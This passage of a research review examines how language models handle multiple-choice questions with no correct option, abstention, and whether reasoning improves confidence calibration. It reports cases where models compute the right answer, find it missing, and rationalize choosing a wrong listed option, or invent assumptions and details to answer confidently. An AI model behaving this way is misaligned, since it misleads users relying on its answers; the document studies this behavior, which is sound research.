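| GPT-5.6-Luna | 80.3% | 84.2% |
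| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 85.1% | 85.7% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 88.4% | 87.3% |
| Qwen-3.5-27B | 77.0% | 83.8% |

The average gain is 2.6 points, similar in size to the Claude gains from thinking in the competition. With only 50 questions, it could easily be due to chance. F1 can also rise even if no more answer sets are exactly right. The two conditions use different prompts but the same thinking mode. Salimi and colleagues caution that a model may reason internally even when it writes no reasoning in its reply, so the direct answers may already include some of the benefit of reasoning.

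## When none of the listed options is correct

When every option is wrong, the gold set is empty, and a model can match it only by abstaining (choosing no substantive option). SATA-Bench has no such questions.

A model that habitually picks one option would under-select on SATA-Bench but over-select here.

In the usual test, researchers delete the correct option from a single-answer question and see whether the model abstains or picks one of the remaining options. They have to check that those options are all wrong. Kim and Jung (2026), in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, give the example of a zoo with 15 toucans and 60 parrots. The answer key gave the ratio as 1:04, but the list also included 15:60, which is equally correct. Kim and Jung excluded 72 of 1,237 mathematics questions because another option could be correct, and 47 more because of errors in the key.

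The model also needs a way to decline, and studies differ in how they provide one:

- **A printed option.** One of the lettered choices is "none of the above".
- **Permission.** The instructions allow the model to write "none" or "abstain", but the list doesn't include it.
- **A stated penalty.** The instructions allow abstention and also say that a wrong answer costs points.

Models may not choose "none of the above" even when it is listed and correct. In *None of the Above, Less of the Right* (2025), average accuracy fell from 63.2% to 28.5% when that option replaced the correct answers.

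A model that declines every question would never pick a wrong option, so a good test also includes questions that still have their correct option and reports how often the model declines them. Researchers also have to count unfinished replies separately, because recording them as empty sets would give the model credit for abstaining.

### Answer pooling

*Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues, September 2026) introduced a version of this test. The researchers pool the options from several questions about the same text into one list. For example, five questions about a story, with four options each, give a list of 20 options. The model has to match each question to its answer and can use each option only once. The researchers then delete the correct answers to two of the five questions and allow the model to write "none", without telling it how many times to do so.

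The same questions also appeared in the ordinary format, with three options and either permission to write "none" or "none" printed as a fourth option. The first three columns of figures show how often a model answered a question whose correct answer was missing. The last column shows how often it declined to answer a question whose correct answer was listed.

| Model | Pooled list | Permission | Printed option | Answerable questions declined (pooled) |
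|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 16.7% | 12.0% | 10.3% | 20.3% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 27.8% | 17.3% | 12.0% | 14.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 69.8% | 30.0% | 24.2% | 4.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 87.7% | 57.2% | 44.0% | 2.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94.5% | 93.0% | 38.0% | 3.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 99.3% | 77.7% | 52.2% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 99.8% | 97.5% | 45.7% | 0.0% |

Accuracy doesn't predict these rates well. Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite both got about 75% of the answerable pooled questions right, but Flash-Lite answered two and a half times as many of the unanswerable ones.

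The models also differed widely on other subjects. With pooled lists, the three Qwen models answered 90% to 100% of the unanswerable questions on every text benchmark. Gemini 3.8 Flash always answered the fewest, but its rate rose to 38% on PhD-level science questions and 54% on medical questions with images.

The Qwen figures depend heavily on the format. In the pooled test, Qwen3-32B almost never wrote "none". When "none" was printed as an option, it declined 47.8% of the unanswerable questions and 10.9% of the answerable ones, so it could often tell that the correct answer was missing. Perhaps asking a model to match every question to an answer discourages it from leaving a question unmatched, or perhaps a longer list is more likely to contain a plausible answer.

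Eltahir and colleagues also report a score similar to exact match. A model gets credit for a group of questions only if it answers all three answerable questions correctly and declines the other two. Gemini 3.8 Flash did this for 30% of the groups, whereas it got 68% of them completely right when no answers were missing.

### Penalties, and questions the model had already solved

When a model picks a wrong option, it may not know the answer. To account for this, Kim and Jung (October 2026) first ask each question three times with the correct option present. They then remove that option and look separately at the questions the model got right all three times.

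The main test uses 1,118 mathematics questions, each with nine options left after the correct one is removed. The prompt includes instructions to reason in writing and to abstain if none of the choices is correct. It also lists the scoring: 4 points for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one, and 0 for abstaining.

| Model | Setting | Accuracy before removal | Wrong option chosen on solved questions |
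|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | thinking on | 91.4% | 8.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | low thinking | 96.2% | 9.1% |
| GPT-5 | low effort | 98.3% | 10.2% |
| GPT-5-mini | low effort | 97.5% | 12.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | low thinking | 96.5% | 13.6% |
| GPT-5-nano | low effort | 94.1% | 15.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | medium effort | 96.7% | 19.4% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | general-purpose | 95.3% | 27.6% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | general-purpose | 78.1% | 45.5% |

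Every model sometimes picked a wrong option after the correct one was removed from a question it had reliably solved. Qwen3-8B's low rate of doing this is less impressive than it looks, because Kim and Jung left out the replies that were unfinished or unreadable, about 23% of its replies after the removal.

The problem was worse outside mathematics. On 340 questions from a range of subjects, GPT-5-mini picked a wrong option on 42.2% of those it had solved, and Qwen3-8B did so on 32.7%. These questions had only three options left, so the two tests aren't directly comparable.

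Changing the penalty made almost no difference. GPT-5-mini's rate was 13.1% with a penalty of half a point, 12.8% with one point and 13.2% with two. But all these penalties are mild. If a model thinks its chosen option has probability p of being correct, and a wrong answer costs L points, answering beats abstaining when

4p − L(1 − p) > 0, or p > L / (4 + L)

The three penalties give thresholds of 11%, 20% and 33%. Under all three, a model should answer if it is fairly sure of an option and abstain if it is sure every option is wrong. The experiment therefore doesn't show how models would react to a heavy penalty.

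The wording of the instructions mattered much more. Gemini 3 Flash picked a wrong option on 31.2% of its solved questions when the prompt gave only the scoring rule, and on 32.5% when the instruction was to abstain if unsure. The rate fell to 9.1% when the instruction was to abstain if no choice was correct. Without that instruction, a model could reasonably treat one option as the intended answer and try to guess which.

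### Making the result fit an option

In some replies, a model works out the right answer, doesn't find it among the options, and chooses a different answer. Song, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways...*, gave five models 300 grade-school mathematics problems with "Something else" as the last of five options. In one version, "Something else" was always correct.

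| Model | Reasoning correct | Chose "Something else" |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 97.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | 80.0% | 16.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | 76.7% | 19.0% |
| Gemma 7B | 54.0% | 2.0% |

GPT-4o had no trouble when none of the listed numbers was correct, but the other three models often worked out the right number and then picked a different one, usually the closest. In some replies, the model recalculated until its result matched a listed number. In a version of the test where each option was correct equally often, about 29% of Gemma's faulty replies and 14% of Llama's had correct reasoning but failed to choose "Something else". Wording also affected the results. GPT-3.5's score rose from 16.7% to 32.3% when the last option was "None of the above".

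These tests date from late 2024 and include no reasoning models, but Kim and Jung found similar behavior in GPT-5-mini. One question asked for the sum of an infinite series. The model calculated about 1.58198 and chose 1.581. With that option removed, it calculated the same value and chose 1.618 as the closest. Choosing the nearest number is sometimes reasonable, since even the official answer of 1.581 was slightly off.

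The other example is harder to excuse. The question was how many vertices a graph needs to guarantee either three that are all connected to each other or two that are not. GPT-5-mini correctly found that the answer was 3 and noted that 3 was not on the list. It then cited a related problem whose answer is 6, concluded that 6 must be the intended answer, and chose it.

More reasoning could make this kind of error less common or more common. A model that can't solve the problem can't tell that the correct answer is missing, so reasoning should help when it lets the model solve a problem it would otherwise guess at. Kim and Jung's results support this. When GPT-4.1-mini had to answer directly, it got only 47.7% of the original questions right, and it picked a wrong option 58.4% of the time after the correct one was removed. With written reasoning, it got 95.3% right and picked a wrong option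 31.0% of the time. For GPT-5-mini, which reasons under either prompt, the rate of wrong picks barely changed (15.5% and 14.4%).

But once a model has the answer, thinking longer gives it more chances to find a reason why a listed option might be acceptable. Li and Gu (2026), in *AbstentionOPSD*, describe reasoning models that notice a missing premise, invent a convenient assumption and answer anyway. They also trained models to do this less.

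Listing the answer options can interfere with a model's deliberation. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) tested Qwen3-8B on questions about what characters in a story believe. Turning thinking on lowered its score from 55.7% to 48.1% when the options were listed, but raised it from 51.0% to 62.9% when they weren't. The researchers saw reasoning models search for superficial justifications of the listed choices instead of working through the story. Every question had a correct option, though, so this doesn't show how often thinking would lead a model to accept a wrong option when the right one is missing.

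### Confidence and the decision to abstain

Abstention may also depend on how confident a model is in its best option. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of this with 1,000 factual questions. The researchers first had each model choose one of four options and used the calibrated token probability of its choice as its confidence. They then asked the questions again, adding a fifth option to abstain and a warning that some questions might have no correct answer.

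GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions. Its first-round confidence predicted which ones far better than question difficulty did. At about 77% confidence, it was equally likely to answer or abstain. In all four models, the confidence stated in words also helped predict abstention, although it was worse than token probability at separating right answers from wrong ones.

To test whether confidence causes abstention, the researchers changed the internal activity of Gemma 3 27B while it answered. They calculated the difference between its activity on high-confidence and low-confidence questions, then added or subtracted that difference. Gemma normally abstained on 28.2% of the questions. At the strongest settings, it abstained on 66.5% when they pushed its activity towards low confidence and 7.0% when they pushed it towards high confidence.

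This is good evidence that internal signals related to confidence affect abstention, but those signals may not reflect confidence alone. The researchers sorted the questions by how much more probability the model gave its best option than it gave abstaining, so the added activity could partly represent a tendency to abstain.

The models also only roughly followed instructions about confidence. When Kumaran and colleagues told GPT-4o to abstain if its confidence was below a given threshold, it abstained more often as the threshold rose, but it was too cautious. When its confidence was 80%, it was as likely to abstain as to answer at a threshold of only about 46%.

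If reasoning models decide in the same way, deliberation that makes a listed option seem more likely would also make them abstain less. The study didn't test this, since its models answered without deliberating first. All its questions also had a correct option, so it measured whether models abstain when they are uncertain. GPT-5-mini's mistake on the graph question was different, because the model had already concluded that the right answer wasn't listed.

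### What happens when thinking is switched on

None of the removed-answer tests above compared the same model with thinking on and off. Eltahir and colleagues turned thinking off wherever possible and ran the gpt-oss models at their lowest effort. Kim and Jung used one setting per model. Qwen3-8B's rates of wrong picks, 97.5% with thinking off in the first study and 11.0% with thinking on in the second, aren't directly comparable because one test was on reading comprehension and the other on mathematics.

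Two earlier studies found that reasoning models' scores fell less than other models' when the correct option was replaced. In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) replaced the correct option in medical exam questions with "None of the other answers". Scores fell by about 9% to 16% for DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, over 25% for GPT-4o and nearly 40% for Llama 3.3 70B, according to PsyPost's *Top AI models fail spectacularly when faced with slightly altered medical questions*. *None of the Others* (2025) made a similar substitution and also found the smallest relative drops in o3-mini and a 70-billion-parameter version of R1. Neither comparison isolates the effect of reasoning, because the models differ in many other ways. Bedi and colleagues also asked all their models to reason step by step, according to PcMED Project's *How Robust are Large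 Language Models in the Medical Setting?*

Studies of unanswerable open-ended questions suggest the opposite. *AbstentionBench* (2025) compared reasoning models with the instruction-tuned models they came from and found that the reasoning models were less likely to abstain when they should. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) also attributes this to the extra training, and found that reasoning models wrote at least as much on unanswerable questions as on answerable ones. These comparisons control for the original model but don't separate the effect of the training from that of the deliberation.

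Two studies changed only whether a model thought before answering. One of them, *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* (2025), asked models about a robot's surroundings, sometimes without giving them enough information to answer. Thinking made models with 2 billion parameters slightly better at abstaining, but made those with 8 to 32 billion worse at it.

In *DeclineCraft*, Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026) ran the larger test, asking 13 models whose thinking could be switched on or off 300 questions about features that Minecraft added after the models' training data ended. When the models had no documents to consult, thinking lowered the rate of correct abstention by an average of 14 percentage points. The drop was statistically significant for eight models, and no model improved significantly. When the models first received relevant pages from before the features were added, thinking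 made some abstain more and others less.

Most of the lost abstentions became denials that the new feature existed. For example, when asked how much protection copper horse armor gives, Qwen3-32B with thinking on replied that there was no such item. Thakur and colleagues count this as a failure because the model had no basis for that claim. Their finding about thinking changes if such denials count as abstentions. This matters for multiple-choice questions because a model that wrongly denies that copper horse armor exists might still reject every listed number, and a removed-answer test would mark that correct.

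## Whether reasoning makes stated confidence more accurate

Some studies find that reasoning makes a model's confidence more accurate, while others find that it makes the model too sure of itself. Much of the conflict comes from measuring confidence in different ways. Nearly all the evidence concerns questions with one correct answer, so it applies only indirectly to select-all questions.

### Five reasoning models and six chat models

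Michael and colleagues, who found language models overconfident on average, also compared their eleven models by type. The reasoning models were DeepSeek-R1, o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4. The "chat" models were DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 3 and two sizes of Llama 3.1. On multiple-choice questions, a model's confidence was the probability it gave the option it rated most likely. Most prompts also asked for a short explanation, limited to 100 words on the multiple-choice sets, so the chat models reasoned a little too.

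Two of the six question sets are unusual. In one, the prompt presents an answer as the model's own and asks how likely it is to be right. About half of these answers are false. In the other, LifeEval, the model guesses when an American of a given sex and minimum age will die, then states the chance that its guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth.

The averages below give each model equal weight. ECE is expected calibration error, and overconfidence is in percentage points.

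| Question set | Accuracy, reasoning | Accuracy, chat | ECE, reasoning | ECE, chat | Overconfidence, reasoning | Overconfidence, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True-or-false trivia | 84.6% | 79.8% | 0.10 | 0.12 | +8.4 | +12.2 |
| Science trivia | 97.5% | 95.2% | 0.06 | 0.07 | −6.3 | −4.3 |
| SAT reading | 97.5% | 91.8% | 0.14 | 0.16 | −13.0 | −11.9 |
| LSAT logic puzzles | 75.1% | 44.8% | 0.19 | 0.40 | +11.2 | +37.3 |
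| Judging a given answer | 52.1% | 52.1% | 0.15 | 0.20 | +14.0 | +19.1 |
| LifeEval | 54.2% | 52.8% | 0.04 | 0.15 | −0.7 | +13.7 |

The reasoning models had a lower expected calibration error (ECE) on every set, though the difference was small on trivia and reading. The difference was largest on the logic puzzles, mainly because the models varied widely in how many they could solve. Four of the eleven models solved more than 95% of the puzzles, and their average ECE was 0.06. On average, the other seven solved 37%, gave 78% confidence and had an ECE of 0.44.

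Those four differ from the study's reasoning group by including Gemini 2.5 Flash, which the study counts as a chat model, and excluding both Claude Sonnet models. All three can think before answering, so perhaps Flash was thinking and the Claude models were not. Grouping the eleven models by logic score instead of label makes the two groups' calibration errors nearly equal on both kinds of trivia, but the higher-scoring group keeps its advantage on the other three sets.

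The two DeepSeek models, R1 and V3, make a cleaner comparison because the company built both from the same base model. R1 had a lower ECE than V3 on five of the six sets and a slightly higher one on true-or-false trivia (0.11 against 0.10). On SAT reading, R1 was better calibrated because its average confidence was higher, not lower. Both models got 94% to 95% of the questions right, but R1's average confidence was 87% and V3's was 73%, so R1's ECE was 0.10 and V3's was 0.24.

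On LifeEval, the reasoning models' advantage comes from lowering their confidence more when the task gets harder, not from better answers. Both groups scored close to 56.8%, which is all the best possible guesses would score because lifespans vary so much. But the chat models barely lowered their confidence on harder versions of the task. Michael and colleagues fitted a line for each model to show how overconfidence rises with difficulty. A model that gave every question the same confidence would have a slope of about 1. The average slope was 0.73 for the chat models and 0.17 for the reasoning models, and Claude Haiku 3's was 0.996.

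Memory may explain part of this. The true probabilities come from public US life tables, so a model that can recall the tables can calculate its chances of being right. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4 check the replies, and it found strong evidence of specific table values in about 71% of those from R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro and half of those from o3. But Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4 almost never used such values, and their ECEs were still only 0.04 and 0.06, compared with 0.085 for GPT-4o, the lowest in the chat group.

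### Overconfidence on hard questions

*Reasoning about Uncertainty* (Mei et al., 2025) tested four reasoning models from late 2024 and early 2025: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek R1, o3-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. The models stated their confidence in words or numbers on five datasets, four of them multiple-choice. The study measured how well calibrated these models were, but it included no general-purpose models for comparison, so it can't show whether reasoning improved or worsened their calibration.

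The models' stated confidence was often above 85% even when their answers were wrong. They were well calibrated on ARC-Challenge and MMLU, two older exams on which they scored well, and poorly calibrated on questions about obscure facts (SimpleQA), PhD-level science (GPQA) and multi-step general knowledge (StrategyQA). We would expect this pattern from a model whose confidence barely changes. If its confidence is always 90%, its expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.05 on a test where it gets 95% right and 0.40 on one where it gets half right. Across the five datasets, the four models' correlations between accuracy and ECE ranged from −0.69 for Claude to −1 for Gemini.

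Mei and colleagues then ran Claude and o3-mini at low, medium and high reasoning effort. On average, more effort improved both accuracy and calibration, but the effect depended on whether the extra thinking helped the models answer. Going from low to high effort raised accuracy by 10.8% and lowered ECE by 5.5% on GPQA, but changed little on StrategyQA. On SimpleQA, accuracy rose slightly and ECE rose much more, presumably because thinking can't supply a fact the model never learned.

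On questions that a model got wrong at every effort level, ECE rose from low to high effort by 7 percentage points for o3-mini and 2 points for Claude. When every answer is wrong, ECE equals the average confidence, so o3-mini became 7 points more confident in its errors, which is worse for anyone who relies on those answers. But these questions leave out the right answers, where a similar rise in confidence could have improved calibration, so we can't tell from them whether calibration got worse overall.

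*Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) describes how reasoning can raise a model's confidence without new evidence. While trying to recall a date at higher effort, the open model gpt-oss-20b went from "maybe in 2005" to "fairly sure" of the same year, though it had found nothing new to support it. In other replies, it invented supporting details and then relied on them. The paper links this to a broader result that models thinking longer try to answer more questions and so make more false claims.

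Can a model correct its confidence by reviewing its own reasoning? Mei and colleagues gave the reasoning to a fresh copy of the same model and asked for a new confidence figure, without letting it change the answer. They tried three prompts:

- A neutral prompt asked the model to reason about its uncertainty. This slightly raised the average ECE.
- A critical prompt asked it to find flaws in the reasoning. This lowered ECE on all three of the hard datasets.
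- A third prompt was equally critical but hid the original confidence figure. It lowered ECE on SimpleQA and GPQA but not on StrategyQA.

The effect of reviewing varied between models, which the averages don't show. Reviewing helped o3-mini and DeepSeek R1, especially on SimpleQA, but made Claude more overconfident. Claude gave a confidence between 90% and 95% almost twice as often after the review as before it. A user would therefore have to test the procedure on the model in question.

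### Longer thinking about climate statements

Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025) tested thinking budgets in more detail in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) attaches labels such as "medium confidence" to many statements in its reports. The researchers removed the labels from 300 statements and asked models to choose the right one from "low", "medium", "high" and "very high". They ran Gemini 2.5 Flash with thinking budgets from 0 to 24,576 tokens.

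Without thinking, Gemini chose the right label 41.7% of the time. With budgets of 64 to 192 tokens, its accuracy reached 45.0%. It then fell to 35.7% at 768 tokens and slowly recovered to 41.7% at the largest budget. To measure overconfidence, the researchers scored the labels from 0 to 3 and compared the model's average score with the experts'. The model's average was 6% higher than the experts' without thinking and 21.3% higher at 384 tokens.

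They repeated the test on 1,053 substances and other exposures that the International Agency for Research on Cancer has classified by the strength of the evidence that they cause cancer. Accuracy fell from 66.9% to 62.4% as soon as thinking was turned on, and was 62.2% at the largest thinking budget. Overconfidence rose from 15.6% to 35.6% by the time the budget reached 320 tokens.

Lacombe and colleagues conclude that longer reasoning consistently impairs calibration. The accuracy results on the climate statements don't support "consistently". With 300 statements, the gain from 41.7% to 45.0% is only ten statements, well within the margin of error, and the fall to 35.7% is the lowest point in a series of many budgets. Accuracy recovers when the model gets thirty times as many tokens, which suggests that too much thinking isn't the whole problem. Perhaps a medium budget cuts off the reasoning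 before it reaches a conclusion. The increase in overconfidence is better evidence because it appeared on both datasets, but it happened within the first few hundred tokens.

Comparisons between models don't fit the paper's title well either. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best reasoning model on the climate statements, overestimated the labels by 0.066 on average on the 0-to-3 scale. GPT-4o overestimated them by 0.283 and the older Gemini 1.5 Pro by 0.230. These models differ in many ways other than reasoning, but the results don't suggest that reasoning models in general are more prone to overestimating.

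More fundamentally, the study doesn't measure calibration in the usual sense, because the confidence label is itself the answer. A model that chooses "high" for a statement the IPCC labeled "medium" has chosen the wrong label, but it might also have said that it was only 45% sure of its choice. If it reported 45% confidence in every label and got 45% of them right, it would be perfectly calibrated. The researchers didn't ask how sure the models were of their labels.

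A model can also match the experts' confidence without being calibrated to the truth. The IPCC's labels summarize how much evidence there is and how far experts agree, and they don't correspond to fixed probabilities. A "low confidence" statement may well be true, and new evidence can justify more confidence than an old report gave it. The cancer classifications also describe the strength of evidence, and some date from the 1970s. To test calibration to the truth, researchers would need statements whose truth has since become clear. The experiment does show that a little thinking moved one model towards stronger claims than the experts made, which matters to anyone who wants a faithful account of scientific opinion.

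Web search raised accuracy on the climate statements to 88.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 89.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Lacombe and colleagues take this to mean that access to evidence matters more than reasoning. But the original reports print the label in parentheses right after each statement, so a model that found the statement online could also have read the answer.

### Three measures of confidence in the same models

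*The Cost of Reasoning* (March 2026) explains much of the conflict because it applied several measures of confidence to the same models and questions. It tested four open models that read both images and text: Gemma 3 4B, InternVL3 9B, Qwen3-VL 8B and Qwen3-VL 32B. Each model answered with and without a prompt to think step by step. The questions came from four datasets covering pet breeds, general knowledge about photos, mathematics with diagrams, and expert-level exams. This gives sixteen pairs of model and dataset.

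Three of the measures have a scale from 0 to 1, so the researchers could calculate their ECE. The first is the token probability of the answer, and the second is the agreement among ten sampled replies. For the third, self-assessment, they asked the model whether its answer was correct and measured the probability of "yes" relative to "no".

The averages here are calculated from the paper's sixteen pairs.

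| Measure | ECE without reasoning | ECE with reasoning | Pairs in which reasoning lowered ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.245 | 0.322 | 3 of 16 |
| Self-assessment | 0.341 | 0.327 | 10 of 16 |
| Agreement | 0.337 | 0.236 | 16 of 16 |

Two studies of the same models could therefore disagree about whether reasoning harms or helps calibration, depending on how they measured confidence. In one of the sharpest cases, reasoning raised the ECE of InternVL3's token probability on the mathematics questions from an excellent 0.047 to 0.200. Accuracy hardly changed (63.7% without reasoning and 62.6% with it), so calibration worsened because confidence rose. On the same questions, the ECE of agreement improved from 0.179 to 0.125.

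For these models, reasoning did little to improve the best available confidence estimate. The best measure without reasoning (token probability, 0.245) was about as well calibrated as the best measure with reasoning (agreement, 0.236), which needs ten replies instead of one.

Self-assessment is the closest of the three to the stated confidence in other studies. Reasoning improved it in all eight pairs on mathematics and expert exams, but worsened it for all four models on general knowledge, where reasoning also lowered their accuracy. Mei and colleagues found much the same with stated confidence, which improved when extra thinking led to better answers and got worse on obscure facts.

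The researchers used the prediction rejection ratio to measure how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The ratio is 1 if discarding the least confident answers first removes all the errors before any correct answers, and 0 if the order is no better than random. They compared the ordinary 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL, which answers directly, with a version trained to reason. On mathematics, the ratio for token probability fell from 0.432 to 0.011, while the ratio for agreement rose from 0.345 to 0.767. But on pet breeds, the ratio for agreement fell from 0.525 to 0.223, even though its ECE improved slightly. Naming a breed depends mostly on recognition, and reasoning did not make the model more accurate at it.

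### Why the final answer looks certain

Suppose a model is unsure whether the answer to a question is B or C. If it answers immediately, it has to express its doubt at the answer itself, perhaps with a probability of 60% for B and 40% for C. If it reasons first, the process is different:

1. The model writes an argument. Small random choices early on can lead it towards B or towards C.
2. The argument reaches a conclusion, such as "so the answer must be B".
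3. The model predicts the final answer from the question and the argument together. After that conclusion, the natural next answer is B, whether or not the argument was sound.

The probability of B at the last step may be 99%. It mostly measures whether the answer follows from what the model has just written. The doubt has not disappeared, since the model might have written a different argument, but it no longer shows at the final token. In symbols, where a trace is one possible piece of written reasoning:

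P(answer | question) = Σ P(trace | question) × P(answer | question, trace)

The sum runs over every trace the model could write. Token probability after reasoning gives only the last factor for a single trace, and that factor is close to 1 for whichever answer the trace supports. Sampling several replies estimates the whole sum. If 60% of traces lead to B and 40% to C, about 60% of samples will give B, but the token probability of the chosen answer will be about 99% in every sample.

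*The Cost of Reasoning* tested this explanation in several ways. For mathematics questions, the researchers stopped the reasoning at different points and measured the probability of the answer the model would eventually give. That probability rose at nearly the same rate whether the answer was right or wrong. Answers that appeared more often in the reasoning also had higher token probabilities, even among wrong answers. Longer reasoning went with lower confidence, so length alone can't be the cause.

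In the most direct test, the researchers replaced every mention of the answer in the reasoning with a placeholder and recalculated the token probability of the same final answer. On general-knowledge questions about photos, this raised the prediction rejection ratio from 0.141 to 0.475, almost as high as without reasoning (0.498). Replacing the same number of random words raised it only to 0.210. On mathematics, replacing the answer raised the ratio much less, from 0.115 to 0.200, perhaps because the remaining calculation still implies the result.

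Research on text-only models supports the explanation. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) studied small language models on hard science problems and found that the probability of the answer token was almost always close to 1. The paper infers that the reasoning had already settled the answer, though it didn't observe when this happened. It also warns against averaging uncertainty over the whole reply. Replies had about 602 tokens on average, only one of which was the answer, so averaging over all of them mostly measured how predictable the prose was.

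*Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) reports an even stronger effect in a model with 8 billion parameters. With the same model and prompt, a higher answer probability predicted a correct answer when reasoning was off and a wrong answer when it was on.

Select-all questions could make the problem worse. A model that goes through the options in writing decides on each one before it answers. If it then gives each of three letters a probability of 99%, the whole set has a probability of about 97%, even if another attempt would have included a fourth option. Comparing whole sets across several samples would reveal that disagreement. This is a prediction from the mechanism, not a measured result.

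Agreement can also be misleading, because samples can repeat the same mistake. Without reasoning, Gemma 3 4B got only 18.6% of the expert exam questions right, with an ECE for agreement of 0.752. That implies an average agreement of about 94%, if the model was overconfident throughout. With reasoning, accuracy was nearly the same, but the ECE fell to 0.542, which implies agreement of about 75%. Reasoning improved calibration here mainly by reducing agreement, and the model was still far too confident.

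*Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* argues that reasoning can lead most of a model's wrong attempts to the same wrong answer, in which case agreement between attempts is high and does not reveal the error. However, *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) found that agreement tracked accuracy across 36 combinations of reasoning model and dataset, though it cautions that agreement is not itself a probability of being correct.

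### Evidence that slow thinking helps

The strongest case that reasoning helps comes from *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, a 2025 study of confidence stated in words. It compared six reasoning models with general-purpose models from the same families, all with about 32 billion parameters. Each model had to reason about the question, then about its confidence, and then choose one of ten confidence levels, from "almost no chance" to "almost certain". Some reasoning models tended to skip reasoning about their confidence, so the researchers inserted a sentence to make them do it.

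In 33 of 36 comparisons across six sets of 1,000 questions, the reasoning model did better on all three measures (ECE, the Brier score and AUROC). On one set of factual questions, the reasoning model GLM-Z1 had a lower ECE than its general-purpose counterpart GLM-4 (0.209 against 0.246) and a higher AUROC (0.721 against 0.643), even though it answered fewer questions correctly (57.0% against 64.0%).

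Comparing Qwen3 with thinking on and off should be the most informative test. On trivia questions, the paper reports that thinking cut its ECE from 0.207 to 0.063. However, all sixteen figures in the main results for Qwen3 with thinking are identical to those for QwQ, a different model. One set is almost certainly a copy of the other, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The general result still holds if we leave out one of the two models, with the reasoning models doing better in 27 of 30 comparisons.

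In the three exceptions, all on multiple-choice questions, the general-purpose model had a higher AUROC. The researchers traced this to the answer options. A general-purpose model tended to give 95% confidence if its own result was on the list. If it wasn't, the model picked the closest option and gave 85%. Both figures were usually too high, but the difference between them helped separate right answers from wrong ones. A list of options can therefore give a badly calibrated model a higher AUROC than it would have on open questions.

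To find out what part of the reasoning helps, the researchers also stopped models at eleven points, from no reasoning to all of it, and asked for an answer and a confidence level each time. The reasoning models' calibration generally improved as the reasoning went on, while the general-purpose models' calibration stayed level or got worse. Confidence stated at the start may also measure something different from confidence stated at the end. *CALIBER* (2026), which describes a training method, treats initial confidence as a judgment about whether the model can solve the problem and final confidence as a judgment about a particular answer.

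Next, the researchers edited the reasoning of one model, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, and asked it for its confidence again. These are the results on trivia questions:

| Reasoning supplied to the model | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.042 | 0.782 |
| Without the reasoning about confidence | 0.063 | 0.763 |
| Without expressions of doubt, such as "maybe" | 0.109 | 0.837 |
| Without alternatives and changes of mind | 0.161 | 0.734 |
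| No reasoning | 0.150 | 0.689 |

Removing the alternatives hurt calibration the most. GPT-4.1 made these edits and kept only the parts that supported the final answer, which left the model with a one-sided argument and made it overconfident. This fits the mechanism in *The Cost of Reasoning*. Reasoning that only builds towards a conclusion inflates confidence, whereas reasoning that includes serious alternatives gives the model some reason to state a lower figure. Studies of stated confidence and studies of token probability can therefore both be right. A model can use the doubts in its reasoning when it states its confidence, but after "so the answer is B", the answer token will be B with or without those doubts.

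In the third row of the table, the model was more overconfident without expressions of doubt, but better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Perhaps expressing doubt lowers a model's confidence in right and wrong answers alike, which reduces its overconfidence but doesn't help it identify errors. Nyandwi and colleagues found something similar in August 2026. They sampled eight replies to each mathematics problem from the thinking version of Qwen3-4B, a small model. Replies that expressed doubt were almost exactly as accurate as replies to the same problem that didn't.

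Nyandwi and colleagues are more skeptical about the benefits of reasoning. They had GPT-4o judge whether the certainty in each reply matched the strength of its reasoning. The two matched in 66.1% of replies from reasoning models and 67.9% of those from general-purpose models on competition mathematics, and in 40.9% and 46.7% on the multiple-choice exam MMLU-Pro. But GPT-4o could see the correct answer, which may have led it to call confident replies "overconfident" whenever they were wrong. For text-only models, the replies it judged well matched were right 99.6% of the time and the others 20.0% of the time, so its judgments may largely reflect whether the answer was correct. They are weaker evidence than comparing stated probabilities with results.

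Slow thinking can also improve the calibration of general-purpose models. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* tested this by adding three examples of a reasoning model's deliberation to the prompts of three general-purpose models. ECE fell for all three on both sets of factual questions. GLM-4 improved most on trivia, from 0.150 to 0.029, while its accuracy rose only from 78.3% to 80.0%. For Qwen2.5, ECE fell from 0.135 to 0.091 with no change in accuracy. This is good evidence that the style of reasoning matters, not just the model's training or size.

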